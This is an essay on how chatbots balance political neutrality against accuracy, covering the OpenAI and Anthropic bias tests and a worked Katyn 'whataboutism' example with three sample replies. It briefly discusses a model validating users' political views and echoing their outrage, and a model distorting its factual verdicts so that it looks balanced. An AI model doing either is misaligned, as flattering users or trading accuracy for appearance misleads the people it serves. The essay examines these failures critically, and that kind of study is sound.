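- Popularity and evidence can point in different directions. Millions of Americans believe that fraud decided the 2020 election, so the claim scores high on OpenAI's "level of acceptance" and low on "evidential support". In a factual dispute, the evidence should decide how much support an answer gives each view. Popularity is at most a reason to mention a view.
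- Looking neutral and being accurate can conflict. Anthropic wants people across the political spectrum to see Claude, "rightly", as fair. The word matters, because a camp that is wrong about a fact may see a correct answer as unfair. According to *Anthropic details how it measures Claude’s wokeness*, training also encourages Claude to answer so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal. If one party disputes a well-established finding, simply stating the finding could make a model look like a supporter of the other.
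- A neutral word can be inaccurate. In Re:Baltica's test, Claude called the Soviet takeover of the Baltic states an "accession", which sounds milder than "occupation" but adopts the Kremlin's version.
- The documents treat hidden slants differently. Anthropic lets operators, the businesses that build products on Claude, turn off balanced perspectives for purposes such as debate practice. In ChatGPT itself, OpenAI rules out third-party changes that would stop users from forming informed opinions. The US order allows partisan judgments that the user can see. The experiment by Fisher and colleagues, in which undisclosed slants moved people in both parties, is a good argument for requiring disclosure everywhere.
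- Correcting people is different from trying to persuade them. OpenAI lets the model explain that a theory has no factual support but tells it not to "try to persuade the user". By that standard, ChatGPT shouldn't behave like DebunkBot unless someone asks it to.

The US order also takes a side in a political dispute by naming diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma, so it is unlikely to reassure the other side that it promotes neutrality. It lets the government judge which models are neutral, which gives companies that want federal contracts a reason to keep their models from giving verdicts that embarrass the administration. The worry about concentrated power therefore applies to large customers as well as to developers.

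### Testing even-handedness with mirrored prompts

Developers test whether a model treats political sides alike by giving it matching requests from each side. They might ask for one essay arguing that a tax cut helps the economy and another arguing that it hurts, then compare the two. If one is long and well argued and the other is three cursory bullet points, the model has probably favoured a side.

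In October 2025, OpenAI tested its models on political topics using prompts whose wording ranged from conservative through neutral to "liberal charged". According to *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, one prompt asked why the country was funding "racist border militarization" while children died seeking asylum. OpenAI did not want the model to adopt the user's outrage, and reported about 30% less bias in its GPT-5 models. The article objects that OpenAI never defined bias. OpenAI measured behaviours such as voicing political opinions, amplifying the user's emotional language and covering only one side, which have little to do with whether the answers are true.

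Anthropic published its own even-handedness test in November 2025, during what Fortune (2025) called an intensifying campaign by the Trump administration against "woke AI". According to eWeek's *Anthropic*, the test used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. AI graders judged whether the model gave both sides equally good answers, whether it acknowledged counterarguments, and whether it refused. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored about 94% to 95%. In April, Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reported scores of 95% for the newer Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6.

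The scores depend partly on the grader. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* compares two grader models. Claude graded more strictly when both answers in a pair were helpful but one was clearer or more persuasive. Anthropic has released the test so other developers can repeat it, which at least lets outsiders see how much such choices matter.

A high score is weak evidence of accuracy, because a model can be equally generous to both sides and wrong about both. In May 2026, a month after Anthropic reported a score of 95% for Opus 4.7, Wilde and colleagues found at least one false claim in 41% of the model's answers about politics and the news.

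### When the evidence isn't symmetrical

Mirrored prompts work well for questions of value, where each side may deserve an equally good hearing, and when the user has openly asked for one-sided arguments. They can fail badly on questions of fact. If one user asks why the NKVD shot the prisoners at Katyn and another asks why the Germans did, a truthful model would answer the first and correct the second, and a grader who wanted equal depth and conviction would mark it down.

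The same problem appears when a model's verdicts are added up. Suppose a model checks 100 disputed claims, 50 that favour the left and 50 that favour the right, and the evidence supports 40 of the left's claims and 24 of the right's. A perfectly accurate model confirms 40 and 24, which looks biased. To look balanced, it could confirm 32 from each side, but it would then have to reject at least 8 true claims from the left and accept at least 8 false ones from the right. If the numbers were reversed, these errors would put the right at a disadvantage instead. Axios makes the same general point, that accurate models can seem biased when the facts favour one side.

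A better target is to apply the same standard to both sides, whatever conclusions follow. Researchers can test for this by keeping the evidence fixed and swapping the parties. For example, they could invent a county official who misplaces 300 ballots and finds them the next day, and make the official a Democrat in one prompt and a Republican in the other. The model should give the same verdict in both cases on whether this was fraud.

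Real claims can help too, if reliable answers exist. Carl's worry was about *b*, the chance that the arbiter condemns a true claim. Researchers could measure, for each party, how often the model rejects true claims that favour it and how often the model accepts false ones. Similar error rates for both parties would be evidence of fairness, even if the model rejected more of one party's claims. Someone still has to decide which claims are true, so this method will convince Carl only if he can inspect the evidence behind those decisions.

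### A procedure for answering

The most defensible policy is to give a verdict on the factual part of a dispute when the evidence supports one, and always to show that evidence. Answering "what about…?" then takes seven steps, some supported by experiments and others only by argument.

1. Split the question into separate claims. Someone who asks why Russia should apologise for Katyn when Poland ran death camps has raised at least four issues: who shot the prisoners, how many people died in the camps, whether anyone intended those deaths, and who owes an apology. This step rests on argument. The claims have different evidence behind them, so a single level of confidence can't fit them all.
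2. Answer the original claim first, with its evidence and a statement of confidence. There is good experimental support for giving evidence. There is some support for matching the wording to the model's confidence, since this helped the participants of Steyvers and colleagues to tell right answers from wrong ones. Putting the answer first rests on argument, although Meta AI's caveat in the sixth paragraph shows how easily a reader could miss a late correction.
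3. Acknowledge whatever is true in the comparison. The support here is indirect and mixed. Admitting fault helped in only one of Chow and Levin's two stories, and they tested a government defending its own conduct, whereas a chatbot is usually discussing someone else's.
4. Say whether the comparison bears on the original claim. This is a matter of logic, and no experiment shows that explaining it changes anyone's mind.
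5. Apply one standard to both cases. If avoidable deaths in custody count against the Soviet Union, they count against Poland, and if a charge of deliberate killing needs proof of intent in one case, it needs it in the other. This too rests on argument.
6. Mark where the facts end and the values begin. Worsnip's warning that experts who blur this line feed distrust is plausible, but it is an argument, not an experimental finding about chatbots.
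7. Say what would change the answer. The dialogues about the attempt on Trump's life raised this question with believers, but nobody tested its effect separately, so the support is weak.

The reply should also be as short as the question allows. In experimental work, longer explanations raised trust without helping people spot errors.

### Three replies about Katyn

Suppose a user asks who killed the Polish prisoners at Katyn, and the chatbot correctly names the NKVD. The user then asks, "What about the 100,000 Russian prisoners who died in Polish death camps?" A falsely balanced reply might read as follows.

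> This is a painful subject for both nations. Poland holds the Soviet Union responsible for the deaths at Katyn, while many Russians point to the Red Army prisoners who died in Polish camps after the war of 1919–1921. Historians still debate the numbers and circumstances. Both tragedies deserve remembrance, and it is important to consider each side's perspective.

Almost every sentence in the reply is defensible alone, but together they mislead. "Poland holds the Soviet Union responsible" presents a documented fact as one country's opinion. Historians do debate how many prisoners died in the camps, but the reply makes it sound as if they also debate who did the shooting at Katyn. It also doesn't correct the figure of 100,000 or the term "death camps". The reply might still do very well on a mirrored test that measured only tone and length.

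An overconfident and dismissive reply makes different mistakes.

> That is whataboutism, and it comes straight from Kremlin propaganda. The NKVD murdered 21,857 people on Stalin's orders. The Soviet prisoners simply caught diseases, as people did everywhere in those days, and Poland did nothing wrong. No serious historian disputes any of this.

This reply is right about Katyn and about the Russian government's promotion of the comparison. But historians do dispute the number of deaths in the camps, and "Poland did nothing wrong" goes far beyond the evidence, since conditions there were poor. The reply also omits how many Soviet prisoners died, so it doesn't correct the false figure. A user who looks the subject up will find that thousands died and that the chatbot dismissed those deaths. He may then reasonably trust it less about Katyn, where it was correct. The word "propaganda" also implies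 a judgment about his motives, although he may simply have seen the number in a post.

A sound reply gives each claim its own answer.

> The NKVD, the Soviet secret police, shot the prisoners in 1940. The evidence is close to conclusive, because Stalin and other leaders signed the order and a secret KGB note from 1959 recorded 21,857 dead. Thousands of Soviet prisoners did die in Polish camps twenty years earlier. Historians' estimates run from about 14,000 to 28,000, well below 100,000. Most died of diseases such as typhus, in poor conditions. How much the Polish authorities were to blame is disputed, but I know of no evidence of an order to kill the prisoners, so "death camps" is misleading. Those deaths don't change who carried out the shootings at Katyn. They do matter to whether Poland should also account for prisoners who died in its custody, and the same standard should apply to both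 countries. These documents can't settle what each country owes the other today, which is a moral and political question. Proof that Polish officials meant the prisoners to die would change my answer about the camps. Changing my answer about Katyn would take strong evidence that the Soviet documents are false.

The reply's confidence varies with the evidence. It states with near certainty who shot the prisoners, gives a range for the deaths in the camps, and leaves the degree of Polish blame open. It corrects the number without denying the deaths. It also identifies the question the comparison would help answer, so a user who really wanted to discuss Poland's responsibility can do so.

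The reply is still much longer than the other two, at roughly 200 words. A chatbot could cut most of the last paragraph for a user who only wanted to know whether the figure was right. It should keep the sentence saying that the camps don't change who did the shooting, because without that sentence the reply would just put two atrocities side by side.

### Who is asking, and what if they ask again?

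The chatbot can't distinguish between a curious student, a Russian whose great-grandfather died in a camp, and someone paid to spread the comparison. Anthropic suggests imagining 1,000 different people sending the same message, because a model's answers are "more like policies than individual choices". The sound reply serves most of them. It is respectful to the student and the great-grandchild, and it gives the propagandist very little he could quote to cast doubt on Katyn.

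Some users will respond with one comparison after another. A fair reply can address each new case briefly, but repetition and annoyance are not evidence, so they shouldn't weaken the original verdict. New evidence, such as a document, might change it. The 2026 Model Spec's rule against guessing which viewpoint a user wants supports holding firm. OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec, and users shouldn't assume that they will.

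The same procedure produces a more tentative answer when the question is less settled. Suppose a user asks whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory, hears that the evidence doesn't settle it, and replies, "What about the experts who ruled it out too early?" If some experts did, that is a reason to give their word less weight, but it isn't direct evidence of a leak, because people can be overconfident about a claim that turns out to be true. The chatbot should concede the point about the experts, explain why it changes the answer only a little, and name evidence that would change it more, such as records of an infected laboratory worker before the first known cases.

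We don't know whether readers would respond to the three Katyn replies as intended. An experiment could show each reply to a random group of Poles, Russians and people from other countries, then measure whom they blamed for the shootings, how many people they believed had died in the camps, and how neutral they thought the chatbot was. The sound reply might do worse than expected on blame, because readers who see a wrong on each side may conclude that the two wrongs are equal. In that case the concession should be shorter. Omitting it might persuade more people about Katyn, but it would do so by hiding something true.
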